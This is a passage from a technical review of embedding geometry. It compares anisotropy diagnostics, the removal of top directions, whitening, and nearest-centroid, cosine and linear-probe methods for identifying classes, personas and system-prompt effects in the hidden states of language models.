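| Mean random-pair cosine | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mean-to-norm ratio | 0.71 | 0 |
| Largest single-dimension share | 0.01 | 0.50 |
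| Participation ratio | 99 | 3.9 |

The first two diagnostics detect the constant coordinate but miss the variable one. The last two detect only the variable one, because variance describes deviations from the mean, which an offset doesn't change. The first two are closely related because, as with centroids, the squared length of the average of unit vectors equals their average cosine. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured both in three models trained on program code. In one model, the mean-to-norm ratio ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 across layers. The squares of those values, 0.94 and 0.98, match the lowest and highest random-pair cosines, so reporting both measures adds little.

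Parupudi found both large offsets and concentrated variance. The last column is the participation ratio divided by the number of dimensions, so a value of 1 would mean equal variance in all directions.

| Encoder | Mean random-pair cosine | Largest single-dimension share | Participation ratio / dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.411 | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.150 | 0.002 |
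| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.002 | 0.119 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.371 |

Across all the encoders, random-pair cosine predicted the gain from other measures less well than the largest single-dimension share did, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.95. E5-large looks worse than Mistral-7B by random-pair cosine because it has a large shared offset, but its variance is well spread. The offset mostly cancels when ranking candidates, as the few-shot image experiments showed. Mistral-7B has a smaller offset but much more concentrated variance.

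In GPT-2, one coordinate holds 41 per cent of the variance, and random pairs of sentences have a mean cosine of 0.996. Parupudi attributes the high cosine to the dominant direction, but concentrated variance can't produce it alone, because centring the vectors would bring the average cosine to about zero and leave the 41 per cent unchanged. The high average also requires a large shared offset, like the coordinate with a mean of 180 in XLNet.

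The two variance diagnostics can also disagree. If the variance lies along a diagonal direction, every coordinate has a small share, and only the participation ratio shows the concentration. But the participation ratio doesn't distinguish one very strong direction from a few dozen moderately strong ones. SFR-Embedding-Mistral has a lower participation ratio than BERT (0.028 compared with 0.065), but no coordinate holds more than 0.5 per cent of its variance, and the alternatives hardly helped. The variance share of the strongest principal direction doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and it predicted the gain with a correlation of 0.94, almost as well as the largest coordinate's share did.

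Recent models also have uneven representations. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examined the word-piece vectors of six large language models and found about 60 times more anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most anisotropic model. Anisotropy therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

### Removing the top directions

To test whether the strong directions cause cosine's low scores, Parupudi removed the top principal directions from every encoder and repeated the comparison. The table gives the averages for the nine crowded encoders.

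| Directions removed | Cosine's score | Reduction in the alternatives' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.324 | – |
| Top 1 | 0.364 | 38% |
| Top 10 | 0.417 | 87% |

As a control, Parupudi also removed ten random directions, averaging over five draws for each encoder. This cut the alternatives' advantage by only 10 per cent. In GPT-2, removing the top ten directions lowered the advantage from 0.148 to 0.016, while it was 0.21 after removing random ones. The improvement therefore depends on which directions are removed. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of variance, because removing a direction also removes any information it carries.

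The removal improved results more than switching to another similarity measure did. On the crowded encoders, cosine averaged 0.417 after the removal, while the best alternative measures averaged about 0.379 before it. Cosine still scored well below the 0.602 it reached on the well-spread encoders.

On those well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those directions carried information about meaning. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, give a reason to expect this. When they adjusted sentence and word vectors to suit linear classifiers, the classes separated into clusters and the variance became less even. Cluster separation and evenness correlated at −0.81 to −0.98 across four tasks.

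Clusters are incompatible with even variance across directions when there are far fewer classes than dimensions. For example, the centroids of five classes differ along at most four directions, so if the clusters are tight, those four directions hold nearly all the variance. Removing the top directions would then destroy the differences between the centroids. Mickus and Attieh's conclusion that clusters and even variance are incompatible is too general, since four tight clusters at the corners of a square have equal variance in both directions.

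In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), the first 28 principal directions of 4,096-dimensional vectors from a fine-tuned Llama model contained 90 per cent of the information that separated toxic from safe text. High variance alone doesn't show whether a direction will hurt identification. With labelled data, one can check by comparing how much class centroids differ along the direction with how much members of the same class differ.

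Whitening is a gentler alternative because it rescales strong directions instead of deleting them. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, whitened vectors using the overall covariance of up to 100,000 text samples. In GPT-2, the mean cosine between random pairs fell from 0.997 to 0.001, and the rank correlation with human ratings on a standard word-similarity test rose from 0.263 to 0.620. But in a contrastively trained BERT, the sentence-similarity score fell from 0.840 to 0.786.

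Ono and colleagues suggest that their text samples may not have matched that model's training data. Another possible reason is that overall covariance includes the differences between meanings, so whitening with it also shrinks useful directions. The within-speaker whitening used for voices avoids this, but it requires labels.

### When averaging protects a centroid

Parupudi scored pairs of single sentences, so the results don't directly show how well the nearest-centroid rule works. That rule could work even where comparing pairs fails, because averaging sentences into a centroid reduces random variation in a dominant dimension.

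The main experiment of Ono and colleagues, which uses the Word Embedding Association Test, comes closer to a comparison of centroids. The test measures, for example, whether words for musical instruments are closer than words for weapons to pleasant words. For each word, it subtracts the average cosine with 25 unpleasant words from the average cosine with 25 pleasant ones. If all vectors have length 1, the average cosine with a set of words equals the dot product with the set's centroid, so the test compares each word with two centroids. With raw GPT-2 vectors, weapons scored as more pleasant than instruments, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening, the effect size was +1.05. Across seven models and ten such tests, whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of 70 cases. Averaging over up to 25 words had evidently not removed the influence of the strong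 directions.

A two-dimensional case shows why more examples may be necessary. Suppose the true class means are (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0), and the second coordinate varies within each class with a standard deviation of 10. With four examples per class, each centroid has a typical error of 10/√4 = 5 in that coordinate, so the estimated centroids might be (2.5, −5) and (−2.5, 5). A query at (2.5, 10) from the first class then has a cosine of −0.76 with its own centroid and +0.76 with the other, so the rule picks the wrong class. With 400 examples per class, the typical error falls to 0.5. If the centroids are (2.5, −0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5), the same query has cosines of +0.05 and −0.05, and the rule picks the right class.

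If the variation follows a normal curve and nothing else varies, the Euclidean rule misassigns about 35 per cent of queries with four examples per class, 19 per cent with 40 and 4 per cent with 400. With exact centroids it makes no errors, even though the second coordinate still holds nearly all the variance. The signal-to-noise formula from the work on visual cortex overestimates the error rate with four examples, giving 43 per cent, because it assumes that the score follows a normal curve, which requires variance in many directions.

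Aoshima and Yata (2017), in *Distance-based classifier by data transformation for high-dimension, strongly spiked eigenvalue models*, give general conditions for a Euclidean centroid rule with a correction for unequal scatter. Let d be the distance between the class means, n the number of examples in the smaller class, and λ the variances along the principal directions of either class. The error tends to zero if the variance along the line between the means becomes small compared with d², and if

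Σλ² / (n d⁴)

also becomes small. Squaring the variances gives strong directions much more weight. If a total variance of 300 is spread evenly over 300 dimensions, Σλ² is 300. If one dimension holds 41 per cent of the total and the rest is even, Σλ² is about 15,200, so the same value of the expression requires about 51 times as many examples.

Removing the strong directions relaxes this requirement if they are known accurately. In a simulation by Aoshima and Yata, removing the true directions lowered the error rate, but removing directions estimated in the usual way from the few labelled examples worked less well. When labelled examples are few, it is therefore better to estimate the strong directions from a large unlabelled sample, as Ono and colleagues did, or to use a correction such as the one Aoshima and Yata develop.

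Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, tested nearest-centroid classification of text with few examples on four datasets with 4 to 150 classes, such as news topics or types of banking request. On E5-Mistral, which Parupudi found to be crowded, Qu compared the nearest-centroid rule with linear discriminant analysis, which whitens by within-class covariance. Because there were far fewer examples than dimensions, Qu stabilised the covariance by shrinking it towards equal variance in all directions. The shrunken version beat the nearest-centroid rule and a tuned linear probe in all 16 combinations of dataset and number of examples.

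The advantage shrank as the number of examples per class grew, as expected if errors in the centroids were part of the problem. On MiniLM and BGE-large, a related method with regularised whitening did not generally beat centroids. In Parupudi's measurements, variance was fairly well spread in both kinds of encoder. But E5-Mistral was also the only encoder in the study built from a text-generating model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of concentrated variance from other effects of that design.

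More examples don't help when the dominant dimension overlaps with the class difference, as with noise–signal overlap in visual cortex. Suppose the class means differ by 4 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, and by 3 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even with exact centroids, the rule misassigns 38 per cent of queries. Deleting the noisy coordinate lowers the error to 0.13 per cent, although it reduces the distance between the means from 5 to 3.

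Deviations from a centroid can also carry information about the class. When Avidan and colleagues enlarged the deviations of ImageNet images from their class centroids without limit, accuracy on 1,000 classes levelled off at 39 per cent, far above chance (0.1 per cent). The deviations were usually more aligned with their own class's centroid than with any other class's. After a random rotation removed this alignment, accuracy fell to chance.

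Averaging also preserves any irrelevant property that differs systematically between sources. Diera and colleagues compared the centroids of 11 programming languages, whose average program length ranged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. The more two languages differed in program length, the less similar their centroids were, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.49 in absolute value, depending on the model and layer. Averaging over more programs of the same kind would make the estimate of this length effect more precise but would not reduce the effect. Diera and colleagues restricted the comparison to programs of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the ratio between the longest and shortest average lengths from about 6 to 1.6.

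## Characters in dialogue: cosine against linear probes

For every token, a chat model computes vectors called hidden states, which depend on the topic, the latest message and the character assigned by the system prompt. Researchers often compare hidden states by cosine similarity. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this method identifies the character. In all three models they studied, a linear probe on the same hidden states identified the character much better than cosine similarity did.

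### Thirty characters, four methods

Sun and colleagues wrote 30 characters who differ in formality, expertise, emotional tone and field, each with its own system prompt and short backstory. Every character had four conversations on each of five topics, including a hobby, a technical task and financial advice, with 15 replies per conversation. This gave 600 conversations for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They recorded the hidden state at the last token before each reply, so the vector reflects the conversation so far but not the reply. The main results come from a late layer, such as layer 28 of 32 in Llama.

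They trained on half of the conversations and tested on the other half, keeping all turns of a conversation on the same side. They then compared four methods:

- The linear probe is a logistic regression. It first standardises every coordinate, then learns a separate set of weights for each character.
- Cosine kNN uses the ten nearest training states and scores each character by its share of them, with closer neighbours counting more.
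- The label-trained subspace comes from the probe's weights, which form a matrix with one row per character. A singular value decomposition finds the ten directions that account for most of this matrix. The researchers project every state onto these directions and run cosine kNN again.
- The principal-component subspace also has ten dimensions, but they are the directions in which the training states vary most, whatever the character.

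The table shows the AUC for telling each character from the other 29, averaged over all 30. With shuffled labels it was 0.500.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine kNN, full space | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine kNN, label-trained subspace | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine kNN, principal-component subspace | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

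In Qwen and Mistral, cosine kNN was only slightly better than chance. The label-trained subspace closed 59 to 69 per cent of the gap between cosine kNN and the probe. The probe itself was far from reliable in Mistral and Qwen. If scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, its AUCs correspond to naming the right character out of 30 about 23 per cent of the time in Mistral and 15 per cent in Qwen, compared with 73 per cent in Llama.

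The principal-component comparison tests whether kNN improved only because going from 4,096 dimensions to ten discards random variation. If so, ten principal components should also have helped, but they lowered the AUC by 0.022 to 0.037, and no number of components tried, from 1 to 50, beat the full space. The improvement therefore depends on choosing directions that separate the characters, and these are mostly not the directions of greatest variance.

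Principal components can be more useful when computed from averages. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) averages a model's states over many answers by the same character and finds the principal components of these averages. Probes restricted to those components transferred better between datasets than probes trained on the raw states. Averaging removes much of the variation within each character, so the remaining variance mostly reflects differences between characters. Sun and colleagues computed their components from individual states, which still contain the variation within each character.

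### Centring and removing the top directions

A shared offset does not explain the poor cosine results. Subtracting the overall mean changed the AUC of cosine kNN by less than 0.005, and removing the strongest 1 to 25 principal directions left it unchanged or slightly lower. Euclidean distance gave results within 0.02 of cosine. The gap between probe and cosine appeared at all six layers that Sun and colleagues examined in each model.

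This differs from the result for the crowded text encoders in Parupudi's study, where removing ten directions greatly improved cosine. In the dialogue models, the variation that hides the character is probably spread over many directions, so removing a few helps little. The directions that carry the character make up only a small part of each vector. In Llama, the share of squared length in the ten label-trained directions fell by 0.7 percentage points over the conversation, a relative decline of about 18 per cent, so it started at roughly 4 per cent.

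The controls did not include standardising or whitening the states before taking the cosine. Standardisation was the best correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests on word vectors, and the probe here used it. Some of the gap may therefore come from preprocessing rather than the labels.

### The comparison with sentiment

To see whether the mismatch also occurs outside dialogue, Sun and colleagues used SST-5, a dataset of sentences with five levels of sentiment. They gave each model 1,000 sentences, each as a single message with no system prompt or earlier conversation. For comparison, they sorted the characters into five groups by emotional tone.

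For emotional tone, the label-trained subspace raised the AUC of cosine kNN by 0.095 in Llama, 0.130 in Qwen and 0.154 in Mistral. For sentiment, this benefit disappeared, with changes of −0.024, +0.013 and −0.063. Sun and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is absent from single-sentence sentiment, but the probe still beat cosine there by 0.029 to 0.091, a smaller gap than for emotional tone.

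The number of classes can't explain the contrast, since both tasks have five. The amount of data explains only part of it, because the subspace still helped when the researchers cut the dialogue data to about 1,000 states. In the dialogue task, unlike in SST-5, a probe could identify the tone from the character, because each emotional tone belongs to about six characters and the same characters appear in training and testing. The probe's AUCs for tone were 0.976, 0.766 and 0.815, very close to those for the 30 characters.

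The benefit of the subspace also depends on pooling the turns. When Sun and colleagues used only the first turn, the subspace raised the AUC by 0.089 in Llama but lowered it by 0.005 in Qwen and 0.003 in Mistral. At turn 15, the changes in Qwen and Mistral were again close to zero, within 0.02 of their first-turn values. A single turn provides only about ten training states per character, which may be too few to find the right directions. States from the same turn also share more of their context, which may leave less irrelevant variation for the subspace to remove.

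### Why a probe and cosine can disagree

Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is +1 whenever the model plays character A and −1 whenever it plays character B. Another 99 coordinates vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, regardless of the character. A probe that puts all its weight on the first coordinate makes no errors.

Cosine similarity uses all 100 coordinates. Every vector has a length of about 10, so the first coordinate adds 0.01 to the cosine between two states of the same character and subtracts 0.01 if the characters differ. The other coordinates shift the cosine by about 0.1 in either direction. If we compare a query with one state of each character, the state of the query's own character has the higher cosine only about 56 per cent of the time.

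The usual corrections can't help in this example. The mean is already zero if the two characters are equally common, and all coordinates have the same variance, so there is no dominant direction to remove. Principal components don't favour the first coordinate, and keeping only ten of them would usually discard most of it. Only a method that uses the labels can find that coordinate. The example reproduces the pattern in the dialogue models, but it doesn't prove that their states have this structure.

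The probe can also disagree with centroids, even exact ones. Take two equally common classes with centroids c_a and c_b, and centre the data. The linear probe with the smallest squared error then has the weights

w = ½ Σ⁻¹ (c_a − c_b)

where Σ is the overall covariance matrix. The nearest-centroid rule uses c_a − c_b itself. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions with high variance and takes correlations between coordinates into account.

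Whitening with the overall covariance turns Σ into the identity matrix. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, prove that the probe's weights are then exactly half the difference between the centroids. The two centroids also have equal lengths and opposite directions, so the probe, the cosine rule and the Euclidean rule all give the same results.

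This equivalence requires exact centroids and an exact covariance matrix. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues' error bound for estimated centroids includes a term of about r/m, where r is the number of dimensions and m is the number of examples per class. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 examples per class, that term alone is about 41, so the bound is too large to guarantee anything, even if the covariance is known. Whitening gives thousands of uninformative directions the same variance as the informative ones, and each of these directions adds some error to the centroids.

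Qu's experiments on text show both the benefit and the risk of reweighting. Linear discriminant analysis beat nearest centroids by an average of 7.1 points on E5-Mistral but did worse than centroids in all 16 settings on BGE-large. With five examples for each of 77 types of banking request, it raised accuracy from 60.2 to 76.0 per cent on E5-Mistral and lowered it from 84.6 to 82.1 per cent on BGE-large. The benefit persisted after Qu reduced E5-Mistral's vectors from 4,096 dimensions to BGE-large's 1,024, so the number of dimensions does not explain the difference.

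### Rescaling that leaves a model's predictions unchanged

Cosine depends on the scale of each coordinate, and some models leave that scale undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, demonstrated this for recommender systems that represent each user and each item by a vector and predict the user's interest from the dot product. If P contains the user vectors and Q the item vectors, the predictions are PQᵀ. For any diagonal matrix D with positive entries,

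(PD)(QD⁻¹)ᵀ = PQᵀ

so stretching a coordinate of the user vectors and shrinking the same coordinate of the item vectors leaves every prediction unchanged.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a viewer has the vector (2, 3). The predictions are 5 and −1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we multiply the films' first coordinate by 10 and divide the viewer's by 10, the predictions stay the same, but the films' cosine becomes 0.98. Doing this to the second coordinate instead would make it −0.98. The model's predictions therefore don't determine whether the two films are similar.

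The penalty used to prevent overfitting determines whether training leaves this freedom. One common penalty applies only to the combined product, so every rescaling is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues show that if the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. Another common penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, which fixes the scale and leaves only rotations free. Rotations don't change cosines, so the cosines are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

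Centroids have this problem too, because rescaling a coordinate in every vector also rescales it in their average. Suppose the centroids are A = (5, 1) and B = (1, 5), and the query is (1, 2). Its cosines are 0.61 with A and 0.96 with B, so the rule picks B. Multiplying every first coordinate by ten changes the cosines to 0.98 and 0.96, so the rule picks A. This rescaling would not affect the probe in the dialogue study, because the probe standardises every coordinate first.

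Hidden layers can also be transformed in ways that change cosine similarities but not predictions. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied a linear transformation to the last hidden layer of a small image network and adjusted the final classifier's weights to cancel it. The predictions stayed the same, but when the transformation stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, about 37 per cent of images had a different nearest neighbour by cosine.

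The argument doesn't carry over exactly to the three chat models, because they scale each hidden vector to a standard length before the next block of the network uses it. Stretching one coordinate changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so no fixed change to the later weights can fully cancel it. Steck's result therefore shows that good predictions alone don't guarantee meaningful cosines, but not that cosines between these hidden states are arbitrary.

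*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the fault lies with the training objective, not cosine. If training compares vectors of length 1, a rescaling would normally change the length of some of them, so it would no longer be an equally good solution. Normalising the vectors only after training does not help, because their directions already reflect whatever scale training happened to produce. This agrees with the results from speaker recognition, where cosine worked well on networks trained for it. Chat models learn to predict text, an objective that does not directly require states of the same character to have a high cosine.

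### From nearest neighbours to centroids

Sun and colleagues tested nearest neighbours, not centroids, so their AUCs may understate how well centroids would work. Ten neighbours can belong to at most ten characters, so at least 20 of the 30 characters score zero for every query. The AUC counts a tie as half a success. If the right character is missing from the neighbours of 40 per cent of queries, the AUC can't exceed 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8, even if everything else is perfect. The probe, like a centroid rule, gives every character a graded score, so near misses still count towards its AUC. This difference puts cosine kNN at a disadvantage against the probe but doesn't affect the comparison between subspaces, which uses kNN throughout.

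Centroids also benefit from averaging. In the example with 100 coordinates, replacing each single state with a centroid of 100 independent states raises the share of correct choices from 56 to about 92 per cent. The gain in the dialogue study would be smaller because hidden states from the same conversation are not independent. But every character discussed the same five topics equally often, so anything a topic adds to all characters alike would shift every centroid by the same amount. In kNN, the same effect can fill the list of neighbours with other characters discussing that topic.

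Balancing the topics helps rule out one confound but limits what the test can show. For each test conversation, the training data contained two others in which the same character discussed the same topic. The AUCs therefore measure how well the methods identify characters in new conversations on familiar topics. Testing them on new topics would require a split grouped by topic. Each character had only one system prompt, so the probe may have learned to recognise the wording of the prompt rather than the character it describes.

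### Centroids of hidden states in earlier work

Earlier research on in-context learning had found that centroids of hidden states can work well. In this setting, a prompt contains a few labelled examples followed by a new case, and the model's answer is the label word with the highest probability. In *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024) introduced Hidden Calibration, which uses centroids instead of label probabilities. They ran 16 prompts per class through the model, averaged the final hidden states for each class, and assigned each new prompt to the nearest centroid.

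Across six language models and ten datasets, Hidden Calibration scored about 20 per cent higher than the strongest method based on output probabilities. Its advantage was much larger on TREC, a dataset of questions in six classes. With Llama 3-8B, label-word probabilities gave a macro F1 score (which counts all classes equally) of 16.8 out of 100. Centroids of the probabilities for the whole vocabulary reached 46.1, and centroids of the hidden states reached 71.6. Both centroid methods used the same rule and labelled examples, so the difference between them came from using hidden states instead of probabilities.

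Hidden Calibration normally uses Euclidean distance, but cosine did about equally well in tests on two models. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that the centroids need labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt, which makes the comparison with label words less fair. The Hidden Calibration study did not compare centroids with a trained probe on the same hidden states, so its results don't conflict with those of Sun and colleagues.

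A label word's probability depends on the dot product between the hidden state and a fixed output vector for that word. The difference between two such vectors may not match the direction that separates the classes. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) therefore uses a trained classifier to measure how separable the classes are, and measures alignment with the output vectors separately. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) tracked both through the layers of language models on three datasets. Separability peaked in the early to middle layers, while alignment rose only in the last ones. So a hidden state can contain information about the class even when its cosine with the label's output vector is low.

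Centroids can match a linear probe once the labels have been used to select the right subspace. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used hidden states from 11 language models to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, with no question appearing in both the training and test data. Classifying by the difference between the two class means gave an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91 in the full space. In a subspace of two to eight dimensions trained on the labels, the AUC was higher by 0.057 on average, and Euclidean distance to the two centroids came within 0.02 of a linear probe. Keeping more dimensions lowered the score. For GPT-2, a probe's AUC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

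Both centroids and probes can fail when the data change. Hidden Calibration used centroids from one dataset to classify another, across four datasets with the same labels (positive, neutral and negative). Centroids from the same dataset improved the score by 11.8 to 38.8 points over label-word probabilities. The gains were still 20.8 and 29.2 points between restaurant and laptop reviews, but they ranged from −4.4 to +9.7 for all other pairs. Changing the prompt could also reduce the gain. On financial news, centroids from one-example prompts improved the score on four-example prompts by only 10.0 points, compared with 37.3 for centroids from matching prompts.

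Probes for correct answers also generalized poorly. Those trained on one dataset had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets together raised the range to 0.73 to 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

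## System prompts: what a prefix centroid contains

Sun and colleagues gave each character a single system prompt, so a method that seems to identify the character may only be identifying the prompt. The same doubt applies to other prefixes, including the learned vectors that *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) proposed for adapting a language model without changing its weights. In every case, the researcher averages hidden states from tokens after the prefix. Those states also depend on the question, the length of the prefix and sometimes the model's reply, all of which can affect the centroid.

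### How a prefix changes later states

In each layer of a chat model, an operation called attention gives every token a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and the earlier ones. The prefix comes first, so it can affect every later state, but later tokens cannot affect the states at the prefix's positions. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves this layer by layer.

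The states at the prefix's own positions are the same for every question. If a researcher averages over all tokens, including the prefix, each averaged vector contains a part that differs between prefixes but hardly varies between questions that share a prefix. Identifying the prefix is then trivial, much like looking up the prompt.

At later tokens the effect is less direct. Let o be a token's attention output without the prefix, α the share of its attention that goes to the prefix, and v the weighted average of the vectors that the prefix contributes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, give a formula equivalent to

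new output = (1 − α) o + α v

The prefix thus shifts the output by α(v − o). This shift depends on the question because o does and because each token distributes its attention differently. Suppose two questions have outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2), with α = 0.2 and v = (1, 3) for both. The first output shifts by (−0.2, 0.6) and the second by (0.2, 0.2). The average shift is (0, 0.4), which leaves opposite remainders of (−0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2).

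The shift also depends on the length of the question. If a token spread its attention evenly, a 20-token prefix would receive half of it at the end of a 20-token question but only a tenth at the end of a 180-token one. Centroids computed from short questions may therefore be a poor match for states after long questions.

Researchers usually record either the activation at the last prompt token or the average activation over the reply. The activation at the last prompt token reflects the prefix and the question but not the reply. Averaging over the reply smooths out variation between tokens, but it adds the reply's wording to the centroid. If the prompt asks the model to play a pirate, the centroid partly reflects pirate vocabulary, which a text classifier could detect without access to the model's activations.

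### An additive model of prefix and question

Let h(p, q) be the state after prefix p and question q, at a fixed layer and position. For any set of prefixes and questions, one can split it into four parts:

h(p, q) = m + a_p + b_q + i_pq

Here m is the average over all combinations, a_p is what prefix p adds on average, b_q is what question q adds on average, and i_pq is the interaction, which is specific to the combination of p and q. The a terms average to zero over the prefixes and the b terms over the questions, while the interactions average to zero for each prefix and for each question.

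For example, suppose one coordinate is 7 and 3 for prefix A on two questions, and 3 and 1 for prefix B on the same questions. Then m = 3.5, a_A = 1.5 and b_1 = 1.5. These add up to 6.5, and the actual value is 7, so the interaction between prefix A and the first question is 0.5.

In a crossed design, every question follows every prefix. The question terms and the interactions then average out, and the centroid of prefix p is exactly m + a_p. If each prefix has its own questions, the centroid is instead

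m + a_p + average of (b_q + i_pq) over that prefix's questions

so it absorbs their topic. Suppose m is zero, the prefixes add a_A = (1, 0) and a_B = (−1, 0), and there are no interactions. Questions about cooking add (0, 3) and questions about tax add (0, −3). If prefix A always comes before cooking questions and prefix B before tax questions, the centroids are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). A tax question after prefix A gives the state (1, −3), which has a cosine of −0.8 with A and +0.8 with B, so the rule picks the wrong prefix.

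Centring can't correct this, because the mean of the two centroids is already zero. Testing on new questions doesn't reveal the error either if prefix A still appears only before cooking questions. With a crossed design, the centroids are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the same state has cosines of +0.32 and −0.32, so the rule assigns it to A.

A crossed design removes the topic from the centroids but not from the query. For example, if a question adds (−2, 0), the state after prefix A is (−1, 0), which has the same direction as B's centroid. A researcher who can run the model again can remove the topic from the query by putting the same question after every prefix and subtracting the average of the resulting states, which leaves a_p + i_pq. Subtracting the state the question produces without any prefix also cancels b_q.

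The shared part m can hide all the other terms. An informal test on GPT-2 used twenty prompts of the same form, such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is", with five prompts in each of four groups: politically controversial, morally controversial, neutral abstract and neutral concrete. Every pair of last-token states had such a high cosine that no groups were visible. Subtracting the mean of the twenty states revealed groups in the last layer, but they mainly separated abstract social subjects from concrete physical ones rather than controversial from neutral. Five prompts per group are too few for a firm conclusion, and the prompts also differed in their number of tokens.

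Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, saw the same effect when they averaged GPT-2 XL's states over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories. The five words most strongly associated with each average were the same for all three genres, and included "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the mean over general text, the top words included "enchanted" for fantasy and "victorious" for sports. The subtraction kept each genre's subject matter, as intended, whereas a crossed design has to remove subject matter from a prefix centroid.

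### A crossed design with 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that chat models can play. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and put each prompt before the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They averaged the middle-layer states over the reply tokens to get a vector for each role, then subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one.

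Filtering the replies can upset the balance. Lu and colleagues had another language model judge whether each reply expressed the role, and they discarded those that didn't. A role needed only ten suitable replies to stay in the analysis. If ten replies remain and most of them answer questions about work, the question terms no longer cancel, and the role's vector partly reflects the topic of work. Keeping only the questions for which every role has a suitable reply would restore the balance, but it would leave less data.

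The role vectors also reflect the wording of the replies. When Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no chat training, on replies from the chat version, the main directions of variation were nearly identical to the chat version's. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions come from the original training text. But both versions read the same replies, so differences among those replies could also produce part of the agreement.

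In ordinary chat replies, the role directions explained between 19.4 and 33.6 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the reply. A centroid can average out this variation, but a single query still contains it.

### Duplicate states

Researchers often sample several replies to the same prompt, but this adds no data if they record the state at the last prompt token, because that state doesn't depend on what the model writes next. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, call this property prefix invariance, meaning that two sequences that agree up to some position must have the same states up to that position. When they changed only the final token of a sequence, the earlier states did not change at all in eight public models.

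Suppose a researcher uses 30 prefixes and 10 questions and samples 10 replies for each combination. This gives 3,000 recorded states but only 300 distinct ones. If a random half goes into the training set, the chance that a test state has no exact copy there is about (1/2)⁹, or 0.2 per cent.

The copies can produce high accuracy even if the prefix has no effect, just as random vectors do when the centroids include them. Each centroid here averages only about ten distinct states, so a copied state has a cosine of about 0.32 with its own centroid even if all the states are random. Its cosine with any other centroid is far lower, so the rule identifies nearly every prefix correctly.

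A grouped split avoids this by keeping all uses of a question on the same side of the train/test split. In a crossed design, the test set then pairs every prefix with questions that weren't in the training set. If some questions are near copies of each other, the groups need to be broader. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) studied factual questions in several wordings and put all questions about the same person, town or film on one side of the split.

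Averaging over replies doesn't completely remove the problem. Two sampled replies that open with the same words have identical states until the first word that differs, so their averages include some of the same states. Checking for exactly equal vectors can also miss duplicates. Kim and colleagues found errors in the code of two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, that let later tokens affect earlier states. If a researcher records such a model's states together with its replies, repeated prompts may give slightly different vectors.

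### Length, wording and template

A crossed design balances the questions, but the prefixes still differ in more than meaning. A 200-token system prompt tends to receive more attention than a 10-token one, and it moves the question to later positions. The centroids may then differ because of length, which can be tested with a baseline that uses only length.

Prefixes should match in format as well as length. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) compared nine tokens of ordinary prose with nine tokens of chat template, the markup that separates the parts of a conversation. In one model, a structural score that involved no task was 1.000 after the prose and 0.000 after the template. This score does not measure centroid separation, but the result makes it risky to compare a template prefix with a plain-text one.

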